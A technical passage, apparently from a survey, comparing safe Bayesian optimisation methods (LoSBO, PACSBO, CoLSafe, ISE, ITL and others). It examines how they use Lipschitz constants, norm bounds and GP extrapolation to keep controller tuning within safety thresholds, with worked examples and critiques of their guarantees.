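SafeOpt needs both a valid L and a valid confidence width, which in turn requires the norm bound B. Fiedler and colleagues remove the second requirement in their algorithm LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization). It assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound E in absolute value. After measuring y at a safe input x, it adds every input x′ with

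y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The proof is one line. For every added input,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz assumption, the second from the noise bound, and the third from the test. By induction, every input in the safe set is safe in every round. When the noise bound holds with certainty, the guarantee does too, so it has no failure probability δ.

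The algorithm now uses the GP only to choose queries, from expanders and maximisers as in SafeOpt. An engineer can pick any β or refit the lengthscale during a run without affecting safety. The noise bound may also differ between inputs and change over time.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the guarantee again has a failure probability, δ. For n measurements, the union bound gives E = s · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/n), where s is the noise standard deviation. With 20 measurements and δ = 5%, E is 2.81s. E depends on the number of measurements, but not on B, the information gain or the size of the grid.

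LoSBO's drawback is that it does not average repeated measurements. SafeOpt's lower bound approaches f as the learner repeats a measurement, whereas LoSBO subtracts the full E from every reading. Repetition still helps a little, because the safe set keeps every point that the highest reading certified. If the noise is uniform between −E and E, the best lower bound from n readings is on average 2E/(n + 1) below f. If the noise rarely comes close to E, the bound approaches f much more slowly.

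LoSBO also has no exploration guarantee. In SafeOpt, when the interval at an expander is narrow, its lower bound is high enough to certify a new input. LoSBO certifies inputs from readings instead of GP intervals, so the learner can move elsewhere once the GP interval is narrow, even if no reading has been high enough to certify a new input. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, but they encountered none in their experiments.

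### LoSBO against Real-β-SafeOpt

One experiment compared LoSBO with Real-β-SafeOpt, the version of SafeOpt with a proven confidence width, on functions with norm 10. Each run had 20 rounds, with noise uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. LoSBO used β = 2 to choose its queries.

Fiedler and colleagues set E to 0.02, twice the true noise bound, which keeps readings at newly certified inputs above the threshold. With the true bound, a safe input whose value is just above the threshold could give a reading below it, and an operator might trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

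| | LoSBO | Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | SafeOpt, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unsafe query | 0% | 0% | 3.95% |
| Runs that did not start | 0.018% | 30.40% | 1.93% |
| Final performance | 90.90% | 82.45% | 88.75% |

LoSBO chose its queries with the same optimistic width as ordinary SafeOpt, but without the violations.

LoSBO's lead over Real-β-SafeOpt depends partly on the set-up. With so little noise, one measurement almost determines f at that point, so LoSBO loses little by not averaging measurements. Its lower bound after one measurement is on average 0.02 below f. For Real-β-SafeOpt, the description gives a GP noise variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1, which is ten times the noise bound. With a prior standard deviation of 1, its interval after one measurement extends 1.03 to each side of the mean. A GP noise standard deviation of 0.01 would have reduced this to 0.14,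 still seven times the 0.02 that LoSBO subtracts.

Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the test functions themselves, so we can't infer from the zero violations how safe a learner would be with an L that an engineer has guessed. The experiment does show how much exploration a learner gains when its safety no longer depends on B. The fourfold lengthscale error that made Real-β-SafeOpt unsafe also seems to have reduced its performance more than LoSBO's.

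### Many parameters

Finding expanders requires a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. The variant LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid. Its safe set consists of the initial safe inputs and one ball around each measured input, with radius (y − E − h)/L. Inside each ball, the learner uses a gradient-based search from several starting points to look for the input with the highest upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x), then runs the best input found.

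Without a grid, expansion no longer stalls at a margin of Lτ. But overestimating L reduces the volume of each ball by a larger factor as the number of dimensions grows. Doubling L halves the radius of every ball, which in ten dimensions reduces its volume by a factor of 1,024.

LoS-GP-UCB has no expanders, and Sui and colleagues had found that a similar rule can get stuck at a local maximum. On one-dimensional functions, LoS-GP-UCB performed slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also tested it on functions with two, six and ten inputs, in 100 runs of 100 rounds each. They compared it only with random search, a weak baseline, and again took L from the functions themselves.

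In their later summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues list tuning an automotive tracking controller and handling several safety constraints as ongoing work, and cite *Lipschitz safe Bayesian optimization for automotive control* by Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues. LoSBO's proof extends directly to several constraints. Each constraint gets its own L and E, and a setting is safe once it has passed the test for every constraint. The measurement used to pass the test can differ from one constraint to another.

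### Averaging nearby readings

CoLSafe, the algorithm in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023), also uses no GP, but it estimates f at an input by a weighted average of all readings within a distance λ. The error is at most Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate nearby. CoLSafe then expands the safe set with SafeOpt's rule, so an overestimated L limits expansion in two ways, by lowering the lower bound and by shortening the step.

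CoLSafe's advantage is speed, because the time for a GP update grows with the cube of the number of measurements, far faster than the time for a local average. On a simulated robot arm with seven joints, CoLSafe explored the safe region about as well as SafeOpt in 410 trials, with much less computation.

However, the proof of CoLSafe's safety theorem has a gap. It bounds the error at one input in one round with probability 1 − δ, but the theorem uses the bound at all inputs in all rounds. A union bound would close the gap, but for 1,000 inputs, 400 rounds, one constraint and δ = 5%, it would make the noise term about 2.2 times as large where readings are scarce.

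### A Lipschitz bound as an addition to the GP

In SafeOpt, the learner needs the Lipschitz constant L to reach any new input. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) uses L in addition to the GP. The robot in this paper knows its own dynamics but not where the obstacles are. It may enter a state if the GP's lower bound there is at least h, or if the Lipschitz rule certifies that state from another one. As in SafeMDP, it also needs a safe way there and back.

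This makes an overestimated L much less harmful. As L grows, the extra region shrinks, but the states certified by the GP remain available, and the exploration guarantee holds even as L goes to infinity. An L that is too small is still dangerous because the robot may enter unsafe states.

L also determines where the robot measures. Prajapat and colleagues define expanders as the states that the robot may enter only because of L. These states form a band along the edge of the safe set. The robot measures any expander whose interval is at least ε wide and stops when none is left. At that point, the lower bound at the edge is at most h and the interval is narrower than ε, so f is less than h + ε there. Therefore, no path along which f stays at or above h + ε can lead beyond the edge.

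The number of measurements n is limited by

n / (β²γ) ≤ C / ε²,

with the same C as in SafeOpt's theorem but without the factor |R(0)| + 1 for the number of reachable inputs. Every query has an interval at least ε wide and therefore uses up some of the limited information gain γ. Prajapat and colleagues count these queries once over the whole run, while the proof for SafeOpt starts a new count after each expansion. With the values from the SafeOpt example, the limit drops from about 67 million measurements to about 67,000.

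They tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot in 10 random environments, with four runs in each. Every variant explored the whole safely reachable area to the required accuracy without a violation. The variant that used L finished sooner because the robot had a larger set to move in and could ignore its interior. When the robot only had to reach a goal, restricting measurements to the expanders helped less, because it already measured mostly near the edge.

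The experiment gave the robot the true Lipschitz constant, and the noise standard deviation was only 0.0001. The confidence width was √3 (about 1.73), which gives a pointwise failure probability of 4.2% under the random-function reading. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about speed than about the joint safety guarantee.

### Exploring target returns

A learner can also explore the instructions it gives to an existing controller. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network on recorded runs of a system. The network receives a target reward and a target safety cost and picks actions to match them. In tests, some networks exceeded the target cost and others stayed far below it.

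Their method, PLS, leaves the trained network unchanged and uses GPs to adjust only the two targets during operation. This reduces the search to two dimensions, or to one if the reward target stays fixed. Wachi and colleagues prove that PLS finds nearly optimal targets while staying safe with high probability, and they report that it achieved better reward and safety than the methods they compared it with. Safety here means that the average cost stays below a limit, so a single run may still exceed it.

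For target costs, a natural reference value for L is 1, because if the network matched its targets exactly, raising the target cost by one would raise the actual cost by one. Suppose the limit is 20, and the learner has certified an average cost of at most 12 at a target of 10. SafeOpt's rule would allow a target of up to 18 with L = 1, but only up to 14 with L = 2.

Wachi and colleagues also analyse the gap between target and actual returns. Under their assumptions, which include nearly deterministic dynamics, the gap is mainly a smooth random function plus a small bias. The random part shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded runs, so four times as many runs halve it. More recorded data should therefore bring L closer to 1. Their theorem bounds the size of the gap but not its slope, so it does not prove a value for L.

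### Where a value for L can come from

Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. They prefer L to the norm bound B because L has a direct meaning. It is the most the safety value can change when a setting changes by one unit, which an engineer can compare with experience of the machine.

The choice of units matters when there are several settings. If f changes by up to 10 per unit of one gain but by up to 1 per unit of another, a common L must be at least 10, so steps along the second gain are ten times shorter than necessary. Rescaling each setting before measuring distance avoids most of this loss.

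Baumann and colleagues note that L can also be approximated from data. Fiedler and colleagues reject this for hard safety constraints, because the learner would already need L to collect the data safely. A learner that estimates L as it explores must decide how far to step outside the current safe set using only slopes observed inside it.

For example, suppose f has a slope of 0.2 throughout the initial safe set and falls with a slope of 2 just beyond its edge, where the margin is 0.5. The learner estimates L = 0.2 and certifies a step of 2.5, although f reaches the threshold after 0.25. Doubling the estimate would still allow a step of 1.25, five times the safe distance. Noise can also make the estimate too large. With noise of up to 0.01, two readings taken 0.01 apart can differ by 0.02 where f is flat, giving an estimated slope of 2.

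If two readings from the run differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs plus 2E, then L or the noise bound E is too small, and the learner should stop. Finding no such pair is only weak evidence that L is large enough, because the function may be steepest outside the safe set.

An engineer can avoid this circularity by using a simulator, where crashes do no damage and slopes can be measured everywhere, including in the unsafe region. The real slopes may be steeper than the simulated ones, so the engineer has to multiply the simulated slopes by a safety factor. A factor of 2 covers real slopes up to twice as steep, but it halves the length of every step.

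## Local smoothness: local constants, local norms and the model's own extrapolation

With one global Lipschitz constant, the steepest point of f limits the length of every step, even where f is almost flat. A constant that only has to hold nearby can be much smaller. Suppose the learner must cross a stretch of length 1 on which f changes by at most 1 per unit and stays 0.5 above the threshold. Beyond this stretch, f falls with slope 10. Suppose also that the learner has measured so often that its lower bounds equal f.

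| | Global constant 10 | Local constant 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest step on the flat stretch | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Expansions needed to cross it | 20 | 2 |
| Margin after one such step past its end | 0 | −4.5 |

The local constant makes each step ten times as long, so with d settings to tune, each expansion certifies a ball with 10^d times the volume. For three gains, that is 1,000 times.

In the last row, a constant of 1 certifies every setting within 0.5 of the end of the flat stretch. At that distance f has fallen by 5, so the learner may run a setting 4.5 below the threshold. The constant was correct everywhere the learner had been, but the step goes beyond the region where it holds.

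A local constant justifies a step from x to x′ only if it bounds the slope of f along the whole line between them. Let L(r) bound the slope everywhere within distance r of x. The learner may take any step of length r for which L(r) · r is at most the certified margin. At a point 0.3 before the end of the flat stretch, L(r) is 1 up to r = 0.3 and 10 beyond that. A step of 0.3 needs a margin of 0.3, which the learner has, but a step of 0.31 would need 3.1. The learner therefore has to stop at the end of the flat stretch, and from there it can go at most 0.05 further.

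To apply this rule, the learner has to know where the flat stretch ends before it gets there. It can't learn this from slopes measured inside the safe set, just as it can't get a global constant from them. If each region's constant holds only with some probability, the failure probabilities of all the regions the learner relies on add up.

Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, point out that a Lipschitz step to a new setting also certifies every setting on the line leading there. If one of those settings is unsafe, no valid constant, however local, can certify the step.

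### Making the norm local

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) applies the idea of local constants to the RKHS norm. The norm of f on part of the domain is the smallest norm of any function in the space that equals f there. It is never larger than the norm on the whole domain, and it can be much smaller where f is smooth.

A smaller norm bound B narrows the confidence interval, because B is part of the width β. It can also lengthen the steps. PACSBO's successor by Tokmak et al. drops the separate Lipschitz constant and uses the inequality

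|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B · d(x, x′), with d(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′).

For example, with a Matérn kernel, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a certified margin of 0.5, the largest step is 0.35 lengthscales for B = 1, 0.06 for B = 5 and 0.012 for B = 25.

Both algorithms estimate B from the data. The norm of the GP's posterior mean can be computed exactly, but it approaches the norm of f from below as measurements accumulate, so using it directly as the estimate would make exploration too risky. PACSBO corrects it in two stages.

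1. A neural network predicts the norm of f from the norm of the posterior mean and from how densely the learner has sampled the region. The researchers train it on SafeOpt runs with artificial functions whose norms they know.
2. The algorithm draws q random functions that fit the measurements up to noise. Each is a sum of 100 kernel bumps. The data determine some of the weights, and the rest are random numbers between −a and a. The algorithm accepts the network's estimate B only if it is at least the average norm of these functions plus w, where w = (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm) · √(ln(2/δ)/(2q)).

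The term w comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of q independent, bounded quantities can be from its expected value. If B passes the test, it is at least the norm of f with probability 1 − δ, provided that the expected norm of the random functions is at least the norm of f. The guarantee depends mostly on this assumption, because the theorem covers only the sampling error. If B still fails after the maximum number of draws, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor the engineer chose, and the theorem doesn't cover the result.

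The estimate tightens with more data. In an example where f had norm 1, the smallest acceptable B was 5.71 with 5 measurements, 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

PACSBO estimates a separate norm for each of three regions: the convex hull of the measured settings (the smallest convex region that contains them), that hull enlarged by 10%, and the whole domain. It applies SafeOpt's rules in each region and runs the most uncertain candidate. This division works poorly from some starting points. A single initial setting has no useful hull, and initial settings at opposite ends of a one-dimensional domain have a hull that covers the whole domain.

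The successor instead places N cubes of increasing size around every measured setting and also keeps the whole domain. With N = 5 and 20 measurements, this gives 101 regions. It also replaces the average with a ranking. For each norm estimate, it draws 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm and discards some of the largest. B is the largest norm left. With the settings used in the experiments, it may discard up to 78 functions, so B is at least the 922nd norm in ascending order. If the norm of f is one more draw from the same distribution, it exceeds B with probability at most 10%, though there is a 1% probability that the random draws are misleading and this bound fails. In Tokmak et al.'s comparison, B was much tighter than PACSBO's bound. A neural network can still raise the estimate, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

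### What the norm estimate assumes

The ranking works only if the norm of f and the norms of the random functions come from the same distribution. Tokmak et al. acknowledge that this imposes a prior on f and essentially puts their method in the Bayesian setting. The guarantee therefore no longer covers every fixed function with a given norm.

Early in a run, the estimate mostly reflects how the engineer constructs the random functions. The weights in the experiments lie between −1 and 1, with an average square of 1/3. Without data, a sum of 500 bumps has an average squared norm of about 167, so its norm is about 13. For a cube with edge length 0.1, the algorithm uses only 50 bumps, which gives a norm of about 4. So some of the early difference between local and global norms comes from the number of bumps and not from f. The engineer has to choose the number and size of the bumps instead of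 guessing B, and these choices play a similar role until there is enough data.

The validity condition for local constants also applies to local norms. A correct norm for a cube covers every line inside it, because a cube is convex. But the learner estimates the norm from measurements in the safe part of the cube, and a cube at the edge of the safe set also contains points it has never measured. Tokmak et al. argue that the norm in unsafe areas is irrelevant because the learner doesn't go there, but their own example shows the difficulty with this argument. A system multiplies its state by a factor a in every step. After 100,000 steps, the state has shrunk to 0.005% of its initial value if a is 0.9999, but has grown 22,000-fold if a is 1.0001. Any practical cube around 0.9999 also contains 1.0001. Whether the learner avoids 1.0001 depends on the norm in that cube, which it can hardly determine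 from measurements on the safe side.

The guarantee for one region also does not extend to a whole run. By the theorem, all queries in one region are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1%, where the factors cover the norm estimate and the measurement noise. The local version applies this theorem to each cube separately. A run of 30 queries can rely on 30 different cubes, and 30 times 10.9% is more than 100%, so the union bound gives no guarantee for the run. Smaller failure probabilities would fix this with moderately more computation. With N = 3 and 30 measurements there are 91 regions, and dividing the norm estimate's 10% failure probability among them would take at least 6,000 random functions per region instead of 1,000.

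The published confidence width is also too narrow for the GP described in the paper. The posterior formulas use a noise variance of 0.0001, but the width formula is correct for a noise variance of 0.01. After one measurement, with B = 5 and δ = 1%, the published formula gives β = 5.4, while the determinant formula for the smaller noise variance gives 9.3.

### Tests against SafeOpt

Both papers compare their algorithm with SafeOpt on a one-dimensional function whose norm the researchers know.

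| Algorithm | True norm | Norm bound used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 2 | 10 | Explored more slowly than PACSBO |
| SafeOpt | 2 | 0.4 | Ran unsafe settings |
| PACSBO | 2 | estimated | No unsafe settings in either comparison |
| SafeOpt | 5 | 25 | Did not find the optimum during the run |
| SafeOpt | 5 | 1 | Ran unsafe settings |
| Successor with local cubes | 5 | estimated | Found the optimum safely |

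SafeOpt's bound was wrong by a factor of five in all four runs, so the table doesn't show how the new algorithms compare with SafeOpt when its bound is correct. The results show that estimating the norm is better than guessing it badly, but not how much the local regions contribute. The successor did explore less well without its cubes in a separate test, but that test used only one function.

In the comparison with SafeOpt at 0.4, PACSBO's random weights lay between −0.04 and 0.04. Without data, weights this small give the random functions a norm of about 0.23, far below the true norm of 2. Tokmak and colleagues note that the algorithm may then return the network's estimate, and the probability guarantee loses its value. PACSBO's safety in this test is therefore evidence for the network's estimate rather than for the theorem.

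Tokmak et al. also tested the norm estimate on its own, using 200 random functions with norms between 1 and 10. The estimate was too low for two of them, fewer than the roughly 20 that the guarantee allows. This test was easier than a real run because the measurements came from the whole domain, whereas a safe learner measures only inside the safe set.

Tokmak et al. tested the algorithms on six simulated control tasks, which are closer to practice. For each task, they trained a controller, changed the physics, and then let the algorithms learn a correction with one to eight parameters. For example, they lengthened a pole from 0.6 to 0.8 and added wind to a lunar landing. The local algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without a violation. SafeOpt frequently ran unsafe settings when its norm bound was small, and mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when the bound was large.

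In the two tasks with the most parameters, SafeOpt hardly explored even with a small norm bound, because its grid was too coarse. In six dimensions, a grid with 8 points per dimension has 262,144 points, but neighbouring points are still 0.14 apart, or 1.4 lengthscales at the paper's default setting. With a prior standard deviation of 1, a step to a neighbour requires a margin of 1.19B, but a function with norm at most B never exceeds B. If B is correct and the threshold is zero, SafeOpt can therefore never certify a new point. In a cube with edge length 0.05, the same number of points are 0.007 apart, and a step requires a margin of only 0.12B. The cubes therefore help by making the grid finer, which is unrelated to the smoothness of f.

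PACSBO and its successor also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, in 15 and 30 trials respectively, without a failure. Thirty safe trials show with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 10% per trial.

### Certifying a setting from its own prediction

A learner can also rely entirely on the GP for extrapolation. The practical version of SafeOpt by Berkenkamp and colleagues certifies each setting from its own lower bound, so the learner needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a safe neighbour to extrapolate from. A safe setting is an expander if measuring a value equal to its upper bound there would enlarge the safe set.

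Hübotter and colleagues prefer this kind of certification because a global Lipschitz constant ignores local smoothness. A function may be flat in one direction and steep in another, and the constant derived from a norm bound is usually so large that the learner barely explores. They argue that a GP adapts to local smoothness and that the steepness it implies can decrease as data arrive.

This is only partly true for the most common kernels. Matérn and squared-exponential kernels are stationary, meaning they depend only on the difference between two inputs, so they imply the same roughness everywhere. The posterior mean follows the local trend of the data, but the posterior standard deviation doesn't depend on the measured values, so it is the same whether those values are flat or jagged.

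Suppose the learner measures a value of 1 at the edge of the explored region and takes a second measurement half a lengthscale further in. The Matérn kernel has a prior standard deviation of 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, β is 2 and the threshold is zero.

| Inner measurement | Trend towards the edge | Certified distance beyond the edge, in lengthscales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rising | 0.36 |
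| 1.0 | flat | 0.31 |
| 1.5 | falling | 0.27 |

With the edge measurement alone, the certified distance is also 0.31. The second measurement shows that f is level there, but it doesn't noticeably increase this distance.

More measurements inside the safe set cannot extend the distance much either. Hübotter and colleagues use the term irreducible uncertainty for the variance that would remain at an outside point if the learner knew f perfectly throughout the safe set. Under their assumptions, their method brings the variance at every target down to this limit plus at most a constant times γ/√n. For the Matérn kernel in one dimension, the irreducible variance at a distance of r lengthscales beyond the edge is

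η² = κ² (1 − e^(−2u) ((1 + u)² + u²)), with u = √3 r.

If f equals 1 and has zero slope at the edge, this formula gives a largest step of 0.41 lengthscales for β = 2 and 0.12 lengthscales for β = 10.

The lengthscale therefore plays much the same role as a global Lipschitz constant. The flat stretch from the start of this section shows this, with a prior mean and threshold of zero and a prior standard deviation of 1. With a lengthscale of 0.17, a slope of 10 is one prior standard deviation of the slope, so the kernel suits the steep part. Even if f is known exactly inside the safe set, the learner can take steps of only 0.042 at β = 2, so it needs 24 expansions to cross the flat stretch, slightly more than with the global Lipschitz constant.

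A lengthscale ten times as long suits the flat part and allows steps of 0.42, so three expansions are enough. But at the end of the flat part, the learner would certify settings whose true values are up to 3.7 below the threshold. To get long steps in one place and short ones in another, the engineer needs a kernel whose roughness varies across the domain, and has to know in advance where it varies.

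With a suitable kernel, a GP can identify a safe region on the far side of an unsafe one, which no Lipschitz rule can do. Hübotter and colleagues tested a wave-shaped function with three safe crests separated by unsafe troughs, starting from safe settings on two of the crests. In 100 measurements, their method found the third crest and SafeOpt did not. Their kernel encoded the wave shape, so a measurement on one crest was informative about the others. Under a Matérn kernel, a measurement on one side of a gap three lengthscales wide gives almost no information about the other side.

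### Choosing measurements that enlarge the safe set

Without a Lipschitz constant, the learner needs another way to find measurements that will enlarge the safe set. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, treat the safety of each setting z as a yes-or-no question. The uncertainty about the answer is one bit if the GP's mean at z is on the threshold, and 0.16 bits if the mean is two standard deviations away. Their algorithm, ISE, runs the safe setting whose measurement should most reduce this uncertainty at any single z, inside or outside the safe set. An approximate formula for the expected reduction lets ISE work without a grid.

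ISE has a weaker exploration guarantee than SafeOpt. If the safe set stops growing, the posterior variance everywhere inside it eventually falls below any chosen level. The guarantee doesn't cover how far the safe set will extend, and the bound on the number of measurements rises steeply as the chosen level falls. With a noise variance of 0.05 and posterior means between −1 and 1, reducing the variance to 0.1 may take 1,600γ measurements, where γ is the information gain. Reducing it to 0.05 may take 230,000γ.

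In experiments, ISE explored much faster than this bound suggests. Bottero and colleagues drew 100 functions of two variables from a GP and ran each algorithm for 100 rounds. They gave StageOpt the same GP-based safety test as ISE, so the Lipschitz constant affected only which settings counted as expanders. ISE enlarged the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt with any of the constants they tried, and about as fast as the expander rule of Berkenkamp and colleagues.

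StageOpt's speed depended strongly on the constant, and setting it too high or too low could slow the search. One test function approached a value just above the threshold on one side and rose steeply on the other. With a large constant, StageOpt soon had no expanders left near the threshold. With a small one, almost every setting was an expander, so StageOpt wasted measurements where f was already far above the threshold.

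ISE expands the safe set in every direction, regardless of performance. The main method of Hübotter and colleagues, ITL, concentrates on settings that may be both safe and optimal. In each round, it runs the safe setting that should most reduce the total uncertainty about f at these targets, as measured by entropy. A variant, VTL, uses the sum of the variances instead. Many targets lie outside the safe set, so the learner expands the set mainly toward them. If the joint width is valid, the method is safe in all rounds and finds a nearly optimal setting within the region it can reach.

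In a one-dimensional test and on a simulated quadcopter, ITL approached the best safe setting faster than SafeOpt, even when SafeOpt had the true Lipschitz constants. SafeOpt's conservative, global rule for expansion, to which Hübotter and colleagues attribute the difference, can be at most part of the explanation. The practical variant of SafeOpt uses the same GP-based safety test as ITL, yet it also failed to enlarge the safe set enough in the one-dimensional test. It selects expanders only by whether the next measurement could enlarge the safe set, while ITL's selection rule also favours measurements that make later expansion possible. In a two-dimensional test where expansion was easier, ISE did worse because its selection rule doesn't take performance into account.

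The quadcopter had four gains to tune and had to stay at least half a metre above the ground. ITL and VTL had no violations in 25 runs. The researchers used a confidence width of 10 and a prior mean below the threshold, so settings far from the data counted as unsafe. A method that didn't enforce safety during the search violated the limit in an average of 1.6 of its first 50 trials.

Bottero and colleagues set β to 2 in all their experiments, which they say gives a guarantee for each iteration but not for the whole run. On functions drawn from the GP itself, between 0.01% and 0.05% of evaluations were unsafe, depending on the algorithm. They also used a stationary kernel with fixed parameters to tune a controller that balances a pole on a simulated cart. In that experiment, 5.5% of ISE's evaluations and 5.0% of StageOpt's were unsafe. These rates are at least a hundred times those on the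 drawn functions, and about twice the 2.3% that β = 2 allows for a single query when the model is correct.
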